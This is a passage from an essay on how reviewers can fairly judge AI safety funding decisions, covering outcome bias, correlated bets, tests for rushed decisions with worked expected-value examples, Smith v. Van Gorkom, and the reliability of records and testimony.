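AI strategy as a whole looks much more like the unpredictable field. Whether a grant or a research programme makes AI safer depends on rival companies, governments and technical surprises that no funder controls. Timing adds to the uncertainty. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that founders of technology companies often fail with good ideas and correct long-run forecasts, because nobody can know the right moment to launch. If that is also true of AI safety, sound choices often fail, and a failure is weak evidence against the people who made the choice.

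A reviewer can learn more from some narrower failures. If the outside testers never got in because the grant agreement gave them no right of access, the ratio could well be 10 or more, since a careful director would hardly ever sign such an agreement. But if the foundation's company broke its promise after an unexpected change of chief executive, a careful director could easily have had the same result. A reviewer should therefore describe the failure as specifically as possible before estimating the rates, because a failure as broad as "the grant didn't make AI safer" could follow almost any decision.

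Nobody has measured these rates for AI safety, so the reviewer has to guess them. Hindsight can distort the guess by making it seem that sound decisions of this kind almost never fail. Outside readers who don't know the outcome can supply both the starting probability and the rates, and the panel can then apply the rule once. If panel members have already read the file knowing the outcome, they may have judged the director more harshly because of it, and updating again would count the same failure twice.

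### What a series of results adds

A single result can teach the decision maker something about the next choice. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck with an unknown share of red ones, where each draw is a clue to that share. If the deck is known to be ordinary and the card is returned each time, a draw teaches nothing about the next one.

They tested whether people see the difference. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. In some versions the classmate drew from a mystery deck first and an ordinary deck second. Switching decks made sense if the first card was black, but not if it was red, so the classmate who lost both times had chosen better than the one who won both times. But among students who read about the losses, 12 became less willing to let the classmate decide for them and 3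 became more willing. Among those who read about the wins, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

A longer series of outcomes can test the decision maker's estimates. Suppose a funder makes ten independent bets and gives each a 70% chance of success. If the estimates are right, three or fewer will succeed only about 1% of the time. If the true chance is 40%, that will happen about 38% of the time. A reviewer who sees three successes therefore has strong evidence that the funder was overconfident, which no single failure could have provided.

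However, the bets made by people in the AI safety movement aren't independent. Many share a funder. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to alignment-focused AI safety research. The bets also share people and arguments. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped persuade it to build large language models, and how Dario Amodei led similar work at OpenAI before running Anthropic. Ngo adds that some researchers justified moving fast by saying that someone else would do it anyway, when the most likely "someone else" was another group of safety-minded researchers who reasoned the same way.

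Suppose that all ten bets rely on the assumption that AI companies will keep their safety commitments, and that this assumption has an 80% chance of being true. Each bet succeeds 82.5% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each bet still has a 70% chance of success overall, but the chance of three or fewer successes rises from 1% to about 18%, almost all of it from cases where the assumption is false. A reviewer who found seven failures would therefore probably be looking at the results of a single mistaken belief, and should ask whether that belief was reasonable when the funder adopted it.

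Even a long series of independent decisions may not show whether a leader or a critic has better judgment, because nobody sees the results of advice that the leader rejected. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models this as a repeated contest between a decision maker and an adviser, such as a government and its opposition, in which one knows everything the other knows and more. The public sees each choice, its result and the adviser's recommendation. It can score each round and average the scores, but both rivals know they are scored this way and care only about winning.

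If the adviser and the decision maker commit to an option at the same moment, a scoring rule can identify the better-informed one in the long run. If one can react to the other, no scoring rule works in general. When the decision is whether to accept a risky project, as with many grants, a rule exists if the adviser speaks first but not if the decision maker does. Reviewers therefore have something to score only when critics publish their objections before a grant goes out.

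The test can also lead to worse decisions. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed rival and secure more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random already secures half. A leader who wants to look wiser than a critic has reasons to avoid the best choice. Real funders care about more than their reputations, so the loss would probably be smaller for them, but a funder whose survival depended on its track record would face some of the same temptation.

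### Which decisions get a review, and when

People often write post-mortems after failures but seldom after successes. Baron and Hershey observe that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. And when someone wisely declines to start a harmful project, there is nothing to review.

Reviewing only failures deprives reviewers of the comparison they need. In the unpredictable field, with its 66 failures and 34 successes, a reviewer who studies every failure will find a careless process behind 24 of them, or more than a third. To tell how much carelessness contributed, the reviewer also needs the figure for the successes, which is 6 out of 34, or about 18%. Nobody looks into those six careless successes either, and the people behind them may get more money to do the same again.

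The LessWrong post *Betting with Mandatory Post-Mortem* (abramdemski, 2020) proposed that the loser of a bet should have to write about what went wrong. One commenter wanted to hear from winners too, having seen winners and losers agree afterwards that the bet hadn't captured what they disagreed about. A funder could avoid reviewing only failures by randomly selecting grants for review when it makes them, then reviewing those grants however they turn out.

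Reviewers also choose the date at which they judge an outcome, and a different date can reverse their conclusion. OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment research made the 2017 grant look better for less than a year. A safety technique that nobody uses for five years might become standard in the sixth.

Apparent successes are especially unreliable when the main danger is a rare disaster. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, give the example of IndyMac, a lender that avoided losses while its hidden risks grew, then failed in the subprime crisis. When rare losses are large enough, most results look better than the true average. If losses follow the 80/20 rule, with a fifth of the cases accounting for four-fifths of the total, more than 90% of results look better than that average.

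The same problem affects any verdict on an AI company that hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. A company whose conduct carried a 2% chance of catastrophe every year would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. If a reviewer initially thought the company was equally likely to be this dangerous or perfectly safe, ten years without a catastrophe should lower their probability that it is dangerous only from 50% to 45%.

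New events can properly change a reviewer's view of whether a decision did good or harm, but they should change the reviewer's view of the decision process much less. If a panel calls the same grant careful one year and reckless the next, and no new document about the decision has appeared, the panel is probably judging the process by what happened afterward.

### Should blame follow results?

Because risks can be hidden, Taleb and Sandis conclude that people who endanger others should suffer when things go wrong, whatever their intentions. They praise a rule in Hammurabi's code, about 3,800 years old, that a builder shall die if a house he built collapses and kills its owner. The builder knows more about the house than the client or any inspector, and can hide shoddy work in the foundations. Taleb and Sandis allow penalties in money or reputation instead, but they reject the excuse that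 someone acted on the information they believed at the time. Penalties also remove bad risk-takers, much as crashes eventually take dangerous drivers off the road.

Good intentions are easy to claim in AI safety. Ngo argues that the future could unfold in so many ways that people can always find one in which the work they want to do turns out to help. This is one reason Ngo distrusts people whose results are the opposite of their stated goals.

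The foundation's grant shows what can happen if people get credit for successes and an excuse for failures. Suppose the director knows that the risk of a broken promise is 60%. For everyone else the grant has an expected value of −0.8. But a director who gets full credit if the company keeps its word and no blame if it doesn't can expect

0.4 × 10 = 4

which beats the 3 on offer from the university group. Judging failures by intentions and successes by results encourages reckless bets.

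Making the director answer for every result creates a different problem, because people tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Return to the honest estimate of 30%, at which the grant is worth 4.6 and is the right choice. If losses hurt the director twice as much as gains please, the grant feels like

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 16 = 2.2

and the director funds the university group instead. The penalties would also be hard to scale. A catastrophe from AI could harm billions of people, years after a decision, and no fine or lost job would be in proportion to that.

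Taleb and Sandis's view of luck also counts against blaming by results alone. They consider two equally reckless drivers, one of whom kills a pedestrian, and hold that the lucky one did something just as bad by taking the risk. By that standard, a funder whose reckless grant happened to succeed deserves as much blame as one whose equally reckless grant failed. A reviewer can apply this standard only by examining how each funder decided.

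*Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* (Levy, 2015) suggests that blame evolved to protect cooperation by identifying people who are likely to cheat again. Cheats try to pass off deliberate harm as an accident, so, on this account, people came to treat the harm itself as a sign of bad motives. That would explain why they blame the unlucky driver more. Levy admits that the theory is somewhat speculative. If it is right, people who blame by results are using harm as a crude substitute for evidence about a person's mind, and better evidence should override it. The urge to blame by results may persist even then, which fits the finding that people who reject outcome bias still show it.

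Levy discusses what people deserve, and leaves open whether punishing by results deters others. Deciding whom to trust next is a separate question. *To Punish or to Leave* describes a game in which one player divides money by choosing one of two dice to roll. One die usually gives a selfish split and the other usually an even one, but either can give either split. The researchers predicted that people would punish according to both the choice of die and the result, but would decide whom to play with again by the choice of die alone, because intentions predict future behaviour better than accidents do. A funder deciding whether to back the same leader again has the same reason to look at the leader's choices.

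A reviewer can sometimes tell from people's conduct, without knowing the outcome, that their stated rationale was false. Safety researchers who had called language models a safer path than reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) later pioneered the use of reinforcement learning on those models. Ngo considers this significant evidence that their argument was insincere. The researchers may instead have thought that a little reinforcement learning was safe. The inconsistency would be equally strong evidence if AI had turned out well.

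A bad result is a good reason to open an inquiry and ask decision makers for their records. Thorough records should carry more weight than the result. If the decision makers kept no records or refuse to share them, much of what they knew at the time stays hidden, and they have little ground to complain when reviewers rely on the outcome.

### The poker analogy

*Playing in the dark*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes much further towards dismissing results. It compares shaping the course of AI to poker, where a strong professional's advantage over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered. By the essay's account, luck outweighs that advantage over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. AI is harder still, the essay argues, because humanity will live through the arrival of powerful AI only once, forecasting skill fades after a few years, and many of the problems are political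 conflicts with no technical solution.

The essay also warns against trusting signs of progress along the way. In the Vietnam War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara and his analysts tracked casualties, flights and kill ratios, which improved while the United States lost the war. The essay concludes that success and failure are both weak evidence about skill, and that people in AI safety can't tell when to change course or what to change to.

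This is persuasive for comparisons between competent strategists. But post-mortems usually ask whether someone was careless, and according to the essay, basic competence accounts for most of the skill in poker. A gap in skill ten times as large takes about a hundredth as many hands to detect. By the essay's figures, a reckless player who gave away ten times the professional's advantage would stand out after about a thousand hands. That is still far more than one hand, but players don't have to rely on winnings. They can turn the cards over afterwards and ask whether a bet made sense given what the player could see. A reviewer with good records can do the same for a single decision.

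The claim that nobody can tell when to change course is also too strong. Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will go well, but a funder can find out within a year or two whether a company let its testers in. That result is good evidence about whether to make a second grant on the same terms, though the Vietnam example is a good reason not to mistake it for progress towards the final goal.

The essay mainly recommends that the field spread its effort over many different bets, including some that most people find unpromising, as venture capitalists do. The example of the ten bets supports spreading effort, because bets that rely on different assumptions are less likely to all fail together. The case for including unpromising ideas is weaker. If outcomes are as unpredictable as the essay says, some rejected ideas will turn out well, but that doesn't show that such ideas are undervalued on average.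 Venture capitalists can also lose only what they invest, whereas the foundation's grant could do more harm than wasting $2 million, because it could speed up a company that then broke its promise. Including more bets of that kind in a portfolio would increase the possible harm.

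## How to test whether a decision was rushed

Speed alone doesn't prove that an AI safety decision was rushed, although critics often make that charge and usually cite speed as proof. A reviewer has to work out how much time the decision makers really had and what they could usefully have learned in that time.

### The tests, in order

Suppose the director of the hypothetical foundation signed the grant agreement a week after the AI company made its offer, and critics now call the grant rushed.

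The reviewer first writes down who made the decision, on what date, and which options were open that day. The date can be hard to establish. Perhaps the director recommended the grant on Monday, the board approved it on Thursday and the director signed on Friday. If the director had already spent three months examining the company, that week covers only the paperwork. If the board had promised the money before seeing any terms, the decision was made earlier than the minutes show, and with less information. Besides accepting or refusing, funders can ask for another month, give a tenth of the money or attach a condition. If nobody considered anything except yes and no, haste is a likely reason, but the company may have already refused every alternative.

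The next test is whether the deadline was real and who set it. A funder can't move the date of a parliamentary vote. A deadline set by the other side of a negotiation deserves more suspicion, because that side may gain if the funder is poorly informed. Such a deadline suggests the decision was rushed if nobody asked for more time, or if nobody could say what would happen once the date passed. However, people may not have asked because doing so seemed likely to lose the offer. Some deadlines are based only on forecasts. A funder who expects AGI within five years has a reason to start work soon, but a two-week delay uses up less than 1% of that time, so the forecast alone rarely justifies refusing one.

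The reviewer then looks for an easy inquiry that the decision makers skipped but had time to make, and whose answer could have changed their choice. The phone call to a former employee meets both conditions. The director may have had a good reason not to call, such as a promise of confidentiality, or may have already known the answer. Hindsight can also distort this test, because critics know to ask about broken promises only after the company has broken one.

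*Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians in Amstat News, describes how Annie Duke joined a group of leading poker players who discussed difficult hands together. Whoever brought up a hand had to describe the situation without revealing what they did or how it turned out. A reviewer can do the same by describing the foundation's situation a week before the signing to outside readers, then asking what they would want to find out and how long that would take. If most of them ask to speak to former employees, the director should have thought of it too.

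Another test is whether anyone sought out dissent. If people with known objections heard about the grant only after it was decided, or too late to influence it, that suggests the decision was rushed. But the decision makers may have already known those objections well, or had legal reasons to limit who was told. A director who listened to an opponent for an hour and then overruled them passes this test, even if the opponent turned out to be right.

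How much investigation a decision needs depends on its stakes and on whether the decision makers could undo it. A one-year grant with an option to renew needs less investigation than a three-year commitment, because the funder can learn from the first year before deciding whether to continue. Skipping a trial period is a sign of haste, unless the partner would have accepted only a full commitment. Some decisions can be formally reversed without undoing all their effects. For example, a foundation that stops funding a company can't take back the credibility its support provided.

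Finally, the reviewer asks whether anyone estimated what would be lost by waiting. Anyone who said "we can't wait" should have had a reason, even a rough one. The lack of a written estimate is weak evidence that the decision was rushed, since people seldom write down a loss that seems obvious to everyone in the room. The evidence is stronger when the deadline could have been moved and the step was hard to undo.

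### What waiting is worth

A second invented offer shows how these answers fit together. Acting now has a 40% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 60% chance of doing harm worth 50, so its expected value is

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10

Suppose that a month's investigation would reveal for certain whether the offer is good. The funder would then accept only a good offer, which has a 40% chance, so waiting would be worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 if the offer were sure to remain open. If *s* is the chance that it remains open for the month, waiting is worth 40*s*. Acting now is worth 10, so it is better only if *s* is below 25%, or equivalently if the chance of losing the offer exceeds 75%.

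Real investigations give less reliable answers. Suppose this one is right 70% of the time, whether the offer is good or bad. It correctly approves a good offer in 28% of all cases (0.4 × 0.7) and wrongly approves a bad one in 18% (0.6 × 0.3). A funder who follows its advice can expect

0.28 × 100 − 0.18 × 50 = 19

Waiting is now worth 19*s*, and acting at once is better if the chance of losing the offer exceeds about 47%.

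The threshold also depends on whether the funder can undo the step. If the funder could withdraw early from a bad deal and limit the harm to 10, acting now would be worth 34.

| Harm if the offer is bad | Reliability of the answer | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the offer survives | Act now if the chance of losing the offer exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 10 | 40 | 75% |
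| 50 | 70% | 10 | 19 | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 34 | 40 | 15% |
| 10 | 70% | 34 | 34 | 0% |

In the last row, the funder should accept even after an unfavourable answer, because a 70% reliable warning isn't enough to outweigh the possible benefit. The inquiry can't change the choice, so the funder has no reason to risk losing the offer by making it. A critic who faults someone for skipping an inquiry should first check whether it could have changed the decision.

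The same method works for the foundation's grant, where refusing has some value because the university group would put the money to use worth 3. Acting now is worth 4.6. Knowing for certain whether the company would keep its promise would raise that to

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9

If the company's offer lapsed in the meantime, the foundation would still have the 3. The director was right to sign at once only if the chance of losing the offer was above about 67%.

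All these thresholds apply to what the decision maker could reasonably believe at the time. Suppose the funder in the table's first row put the chance of losing the offer at 80%, when the true chance was 20%. By the funder's estimate, waiting was worth only 8, so acting now was correct. Waiting was actually worth 32. Whether the funder rushed depends on the basis for the 80% estimate. If a rival funder had told several people that it was ready to sign, the estimate was reasonable and the mistake was a wrong forecast. If the estimate reflected only a general sense that everything in AI moves fast, the funder rushed and gave up 22 units of expected value by not making a simple check.

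Often the check is to ask for more time. If the other side has a 25% chance of agreeing to wait for the perfect answer, and otherwise leaves the offer as it was, asking is worth

0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5

compared with 10 for signing without asking. A request that might offend the other side is worth less, but here it would be worth making even if every refusal ended the negotiation half the time.

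This calculation omits the cost of the investigation. If it cost 5 in staff time, the 75% threshold would fall to 62.5%. A reviewer will rarely know any of these figures accurately, but rough estimates can show whether the verdict depends on them. A funder who faced a 5% chance of losing the offer should have waited in both rows where the harm is 50.

### Four combinations of process and result

Whether a decision was rushed is separate from whether it turned out well, so there are four possible combinations. Amstat News names all four in a grid that contrasts good and bad decisions, and the same names fit careful and rushed ones.

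| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Careful process | Deserved win | Bad beat |
| Rushed process | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

The column calls dumb luck, where a flawed process leads to a good outcome, the most damaging combination because the reward encourages people to repeat the process. That is plausible for choices that recur many times, especially in a field that mostly reviews its failures. But when a choice could end in catastrophe, a single case of just deserts, where a flawed process leads to a bad outcome, could do more damage than many lucky successes.

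Deciding where a case belongs can be difficult even for the people involved. The column gives an example from duck hunting in the United States, where officials used a model to recommend how generous each hunting season should be. In a dry year with few ducks, the model recommended another generous season, partly because the officials would learn a lot from a heavy harvest in a poor year. The technical team had doubts but accepted the recommendation because it wanted to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system. It later learned that none of the regulators had used the full season they were allowed, which spared the ducks. The column leaves open whether this was a deserved win or dumb luck. A reviewer would want to know whether the team had reason to expect that restraint. If it didn't, the restraint was luck and the team should have examined the model more closely.

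### A hurried sale at a high price

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is a well-documented case of a rushed decision whose result no one had shown to be bad. It concerned Trans Union, which earned most of its money by leasing railcars. In July 1980 its managers gave the board a five-year forecast, in which they wrote of the company's surplus cash that "we have sufficient time to fully develop our course of action". They did not list selling the company as an option.

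On 13 September the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, visited Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist, and suggested that Pritzker buy Trans Union for $55 a share. Five days later Pritzker demanded a decision by the evening of Sunday the 21st. The board met at noon on Saturday. Only Van Gorkom and the company's president knew beforehand what the meeting was for. The directors heard a 20-minute talk, had no documents about the sale in front of them, and approved it after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, before he or any other director had read it.

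The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent by three votes to two. Most of the tests for rush also indicate that the decision was rushed. Pritzker, the buyer, had set the deadline, and the majority saw no "crisis or emergency" that required a decision that day. The court noted that the directors didn't consider pausing the meeting for a few hours or asking Pritzker for an extension.

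The directors also skipped questions that would have taken minutes. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range. No director asked why, or whether his department could value the company in the 36 hours that remained. Romans would have explained that his figures showed only whether a buyer could repay its loans out of Trans Union's cash flow. Van Gorkom had arrived at $55 by a similar calculation. An hour before the board met, nearly all the senior managers had opposed the sale, and Romans had called the price too low. Van Gorkom didn't tell the board about their objections.

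The agreement was also hard to undo. It barred Trans Union from seeking other bids and promised Pritzker a million new shares at $38 each once the financing was in place. Several directors later testified that a lawyer had warned them shareholders might sue if they refused the offer. The court's majority replied that directors facing difficult choices may be sued whatever they do, and that this risk does not justify an uninformed choice.

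Justice McNeilly, dissenting, argued that these directors could make a good decision on the spot because they already knew the company well. The five who worked at Trans Union had been there for a combined 116 years, and one of the outside directors had been involved in more than 30 takeovers. Consultants had recently finished an 18-month study of the business. McNeilly is right that preparation can make a fast decision a careful one, but the preparation has to bear on the question the board is deciding. According to the majority, nobody mentioned the study or the five-year forecast at the meeting, and neither included a valuation of the company.

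The price of $55 a share looked good, at 48% above the last closing price and 39% above the highest price of the previous six years. The majority considered this premium a poor guide to the shares' value because the directors believed that the market undervalued the company. But the shareholders who sued had not claimed that $55 was grossly inadequate, and the trial court hadn't found that it was. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a hearing on the shares' fair value, with damages only if that value was above $55. It had therefore decided that the process was bad before anyone knew whether it had cost the shareholders any money.

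The directors also pointed out that no other buyer completed a better deal in the months before the shareholders voted. The majority refused to count this, and judged the September decision only by the information reasonably available at the time. The same rule would have stopped the shareholders from using a later, higher bid as proof of haste.

The later events were poor evidence because the agreement had shaped them. The investment firm KKR offered $60 a share in December, conditional on financing, but withdrew within hours when a key Trans Union manager dropped out of its group. General Electric's credit arm was prepared to offer $2 to $5 more than Pritzker but needed another 60 to 90 days, and Pritzker refused to postpone the vote. A reviewer of an AI safety grant may face the same problem. If other funders stay away after one commits early, that doesn't show that nobody else would have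 funded the project.

### The business judgment rule and its limits

The business judgment rule allowed the court to condemn the process without ruling on the price. Under this rule, judges presume that a company's directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a challenger overcomes that presumption, judges don't ask whether the decision was wise. *Directors 'And Officers' Duties Of Care And Loyalty* summarizes Delaware's standard of care in making decisions as "process due care only", with irrationality as the outer limit.

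Judges defer in this way partly because they want directors to take sensible risks. Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, quotes a ruling on Citigroup's directors after the financial crisis, which says that the rule lets directors take on risky transactions without fearing personal liability if they turn out poorly. This addresses the problem of the foundation director who passes up a good grant because losses feel worse than equivalent gains feel good.

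*The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule*, a legal textbook chapter, quotes a Delaware ruling from 2000 that lists exceptions to this deference.

The chapter's list covers directors who have a personal interest, lack independence or act in bad faith, decisions with no rational business purpose, and decisions reached through a grossly negligent process, such as by failing to consider important facts that were reasonably available. The Trans Union directors fell into the last category.

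A reviewer can borrow the rule's focus on process, but not its threshold of gross negligence. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains that the standard judges use to review directors is always more forgiving than the standard of conduct directors are supposed to meet. A board can be careless without being grossly negligent, and a post-mortem can report that carelessness because it awards no damages.

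Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)* describes the Trans Union case as the only one in which Delaware courts made directors with no conflict of interest pay for a breach of the duty of care. After the ruling, the cost of directors' liability insurance soared, and Delaware's legislature let companies adopt charters that exempt directors from such damages. According to the casebook, a court probably would not impose liability on the same facts today, and the case was a policy experiment whose result lawmakers disliked. Lawmakers rejected making directors pay for haste, but the legal doctrine stayed the same, so a reviewer can still use the court's questions.

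One weakness of a process standard is that people can satisfy it with paperwork. A board could commission a valuation, leave it unread and still have something to show a judge. The majority didn't require an outside valuation, and accepted that a company's own managers are often better placed to provide one. It considered whether the directors had asked the questions that the decision depended on. The rule also doesn't help when nobody made a decision. If a board never discussed a risk, there is no process to review, and the complaint should be about neglect.

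### Haste or some other fault

A decision can fail several of these tests for reasons other than haste, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

| Fault | What a reviewer would expect to find | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | The decision makers knew which questions mattered but left them open, and they ask such questions when they have longer | Yes |
| Inexperience | They spent their time on minor questions, and experienced people given the same hours ask different ones | Not without advice |
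| Deference | They relied on one person's word, in slow decisions as well as fast ones | Not unless someone else spoke up |
| Conflict of interest | Inquiry stopped wherever it might have threatened the option that benefited someone involved | Probably not |
| Wrong forecast | They asked the right questions and reached a defensible estimate that proved wrong | Only if better information was within reach |

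The most useful comparison is with decisions that the same people made without time pressure. For example, Trans Union's directors met on 8 October, more than two weeks after Pritzker's deadline had passed, to approve changes to the agreement. The changes weren't in writing, and rather than wait two days for the text, the directors approved Van Gorkom's description of them and left him to sign. The final wording made it harder for Trans Union to accept a better offer, when the directors had meant to make it easier. Some managers were threatening to resign, so the board had a reason to act soon, but the fact that it relied on Van Gorkom's account again suggests that deference to him contributed at least as much to the September decision as the deadline did. An extra week in September might have changed little unless somebody had used it to question him.

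Inexperience fits the case less well. None of the directors was an investment banker or a trained financial analyst, but four of the outside directors were chief executives, and no director needed special training to ask Romans how he had reached his figures.

Van Gorkom may also have had a conflict of interest. He was almost 65, the mandatory retirement age, and owned 75,000 shares, worth about $4.1 million at Pritzker's price. Like the other shareholders, he gained from a higher price, but someone close to retirement might prefer a quick sale to a slower one at a slightly higher price. However, the shareholders alleged no fraud or self-dealing, and Van Gorkom had earlier vetoed a buyout by the company's managers because it could create a conflict of interest for them. Suspicion would be stronger if he had investigated the deal's advantages thoroughly and avoided only its drawbacks, but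 he hadn't read the agreement at all.

Delaware law treats haste and conflicts of interest differently. As Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* explains, a company's charter can excuse directors from damages for a lack of care but not for disloyalty or bad faith. When most of a board has a conflict, judges may also drop the business judgment rule and examine whether the deal was fair. A reviewer has a similar reason to separate the two faults, because a mandatory waiting period might cure haste but would give someone with a conflict more time to build a case for what they already wanted.

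A wrong forecast can be the hardest fault to tell from haste, because afterwards both look like a failure to see what was coming. Amstat News gives the example of a series of numbers that suddenly jumps to a new level. A forecaster who has only past data keeps predicting the old level for a while, even with a sound method. An analyst who has the whole series draws a smooth curve that seems to anticipate the jump. Critics who compare a funder's forecast with that curve will conclude that the funder should have looked harder, when there may have been nothing yet to find. To show that the decision was rushed, they need to name something the funder could have learned before making it.

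### From regret to a usable lesson

Even a correct diagnosis can produce a useless lesson. Nate Soares, who ran an AI safety research organisation and posts online as So8res, wrote about this in *A personal reflection on SBF* (2023). The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, when it emerged that billions of dollars of customers' money were missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to causes that many people in AI safety support.

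In the discussion below the essay, Soares describes a gambler who bets on 32 at roulette and sees the ball land on 23. Concluding "I should have bet 23" is useless, because nobody could have known where the ball would land. It would be more useful to realise that the bet had a negative expected value. An American wheel has 38 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so each dollar bet loses about five cents on average, whether it is on 23 or 32.

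Better still, the gambler could look for the moments when they might have noticed this. Soares imagines three: when the gambler's partner tried to explain expected value, when the gambler sneaked out of the house feeling guilty, and when the gambler suppressed a last doubt before betting. Remembering such moments could help someone recognise the next one.

For the foundation, "we should have funded the university group" is like wishing for 23. "We should have noticed that a 50% risk made the grant worth only 1" is better, but it leaves out how to notice. Suppose the director had thought of calling a former employee on the Tuesday, but dropped the idea because it felt disloyal to the company's founder, an old friend. The next director could watch for that feeling.

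The gambler's bet was already bad when it was placed, but the director may have nothing to regret if the foundation's 30% estimate was sound and no easy inquiry would have changed it. Soares makes the same distinction, and looks only for wrong steps that people could realistically avoid in future, not for good steps that ended badly. He also warns against burdensome policies meant to prevent the last disaster. A foundation that banned all grants to companies after one broken promise would avoid repeating that loss, but would also give up every grant worth 4.6.

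Lessons of this kind depend on remembering a passing doubt, and memory is unreliable. Soares recalled encouraging a friend to speak publicly about Bankman-Fried's conduct. The friend confirmed this, but also recalled a part of the conversation that Soares had forgotten, in which Soares had argued that it was probably good for the world if Bankman-Fried had a lot of power.

Soares's account of his own mistakes also shows why it matters to identify the right fault. He heard in early 2018 that several friends had fallen out badly with Bankman-Fried, and heard worse stories in late 2020. He didn't press for details, partly because he believed a legal agreement restricted what one friend could say. When that friend asked whether Bankman-Fried's success would be good for the world, Soares considered only whether Bankman-Fried meant well, not how much harm he might do along the way. Soares now plans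 to ask friends more questions about their bad experiences. Advice to slow down would not have helped him, because he had more than four years between the first warnings and FTX's collapse.

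## Records, testimony and decision logs as evidence

Soares found out that he had forgotten part of a conversation about Bankman-Fried only because his friend remembered it. Any witness in a review of an AI safety decision may also have forgotten something without knowing it, so reviewers usually turn to documents from the time. But people write documents for their own purposes, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others.

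### Five kinds of evidence, ranked

The ranking below answers one question: what did the decision makers know, expect and consider before the outcome?

| Rank | Evidence | What it can prove | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private records made before the outcome | What a person knew, feared or expected on a given date | People write to persuade colleagues, vent in diaries, and save their worst doubts for the phone |
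| 2 | Published rationales from the time | Which reasons the decision makers would defend in public, and any forecasts they made | The writers have an audience, and leave out doubts that would embarrass them or a partner |
| 3 | Criticism from the time | That somebody had already thought of the objection | The decision makers may never have seen it, and reviewers remember the critics who turned out right |
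| 4 | Sworn testimony years later | Who was present, what was discussed, what an obscure document refers to | The witness knows the outcome and often has a side |
| 5 | Interviews and memoirs | Motives that nobody wrote down, and leads to other evidence | The same faults as testimony, with no penalty for lying and no opposing lawyer |

Private records written before the outcome rank first as evidence because the outcome can't have influenced them. If a foundation's director emailed a colleague in March that an AI company would probably keep its promise, the email is still proof in December that the director said so. It is less certain that the director believed it, since the director may have been trying to win the colleague's vote on a grant to the company.

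A lack of written doubts is harder to interpret. It probably means the director was confident if their emails about other grants are full of worries, but it means almost nothing if they never put worries in writing. A reviewer can check which is true by reading a few files on unrelated decisions.

Published rationales, such as Open Philanthropy's page on its grant to OpenAI, have a fixed date, and their writers knew that critics would read them. But a funder is unlikely to say publicly that it distrusts the founder of an organization it has just funded. Even so, a published forecast with a number and a deadline is better evidence of what someone expected than a private email that calls a plan "promising".

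Criticism from the time is useful mainly for rebutting the excuse that nobody could have thought of a problem. It proves little about the decision makers unless the reviewer shows that they read it or that a reasonable inquiry would have found it. The reviewer also needs to count the predictions that turned out wrong, because if forty people each predicted a different way for a grant to fail, one of them may well look prophetic later.

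Testimony ranks below all of these because the oath and cross-examination deter lying but do little about a sincere witness whose memory has changed.

### Remembered forecasts

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how accurately people remember their own forecasts. Before President Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students how likely various outcomes were, including a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. After the trips, they asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given. When the gap was short, about two-thirds remembered their forecasts as closer to what had happened than they really were. After three to six months, more than four-fifths did. According to Bernstein et al. (2016) in *Looking Backward And Forward*, people who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled having thought it likely.

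These students had written down numbers, had no reputation at stake and waited at most half a year before recalling them, whereas witnesses to AI safety decisions usually wrote down no number, care a great deal about how they look and may testify a decade later. Nobody has measured how much memories change under those conditions, but there is little reason to expect them to change less than the students' did.

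A reviewer should give little weight to a statement such as "I thought at the time that there was a serious risk", whether it comes from a critic or from someone who approved the decision. If five former employees all recall expecting trouble, their accounts are not five independent confirmations, because knowing the outcome may have shifted all five memories in the same direction. This matters for the testimony about Altman's firing, which witnesses gave after they knew he had returned.

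Testimony can still be useful despite the experiment's result. Fischhoff and Beyth tested memory for probabilities, and a witness may be far more reliable about who was in the room or whether anyone had seen a contract. An interviewer can also check a witness's memory by asking what they estimated at the time before showing them the email that contains the estimate. If the remembered and recorded estimates are far apart, the interviewer has a reason to distrust that person's other recollections of what they expected. Showing the email first would hide the problem, because the witness would agree with it.

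### What *Musk v. Altman* brought out

Lawsuits can expose private records that reviewers of AI safety decisions seldom see. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. By then the dispute had made years of the founders' emails and part of Brockman's private journal public.

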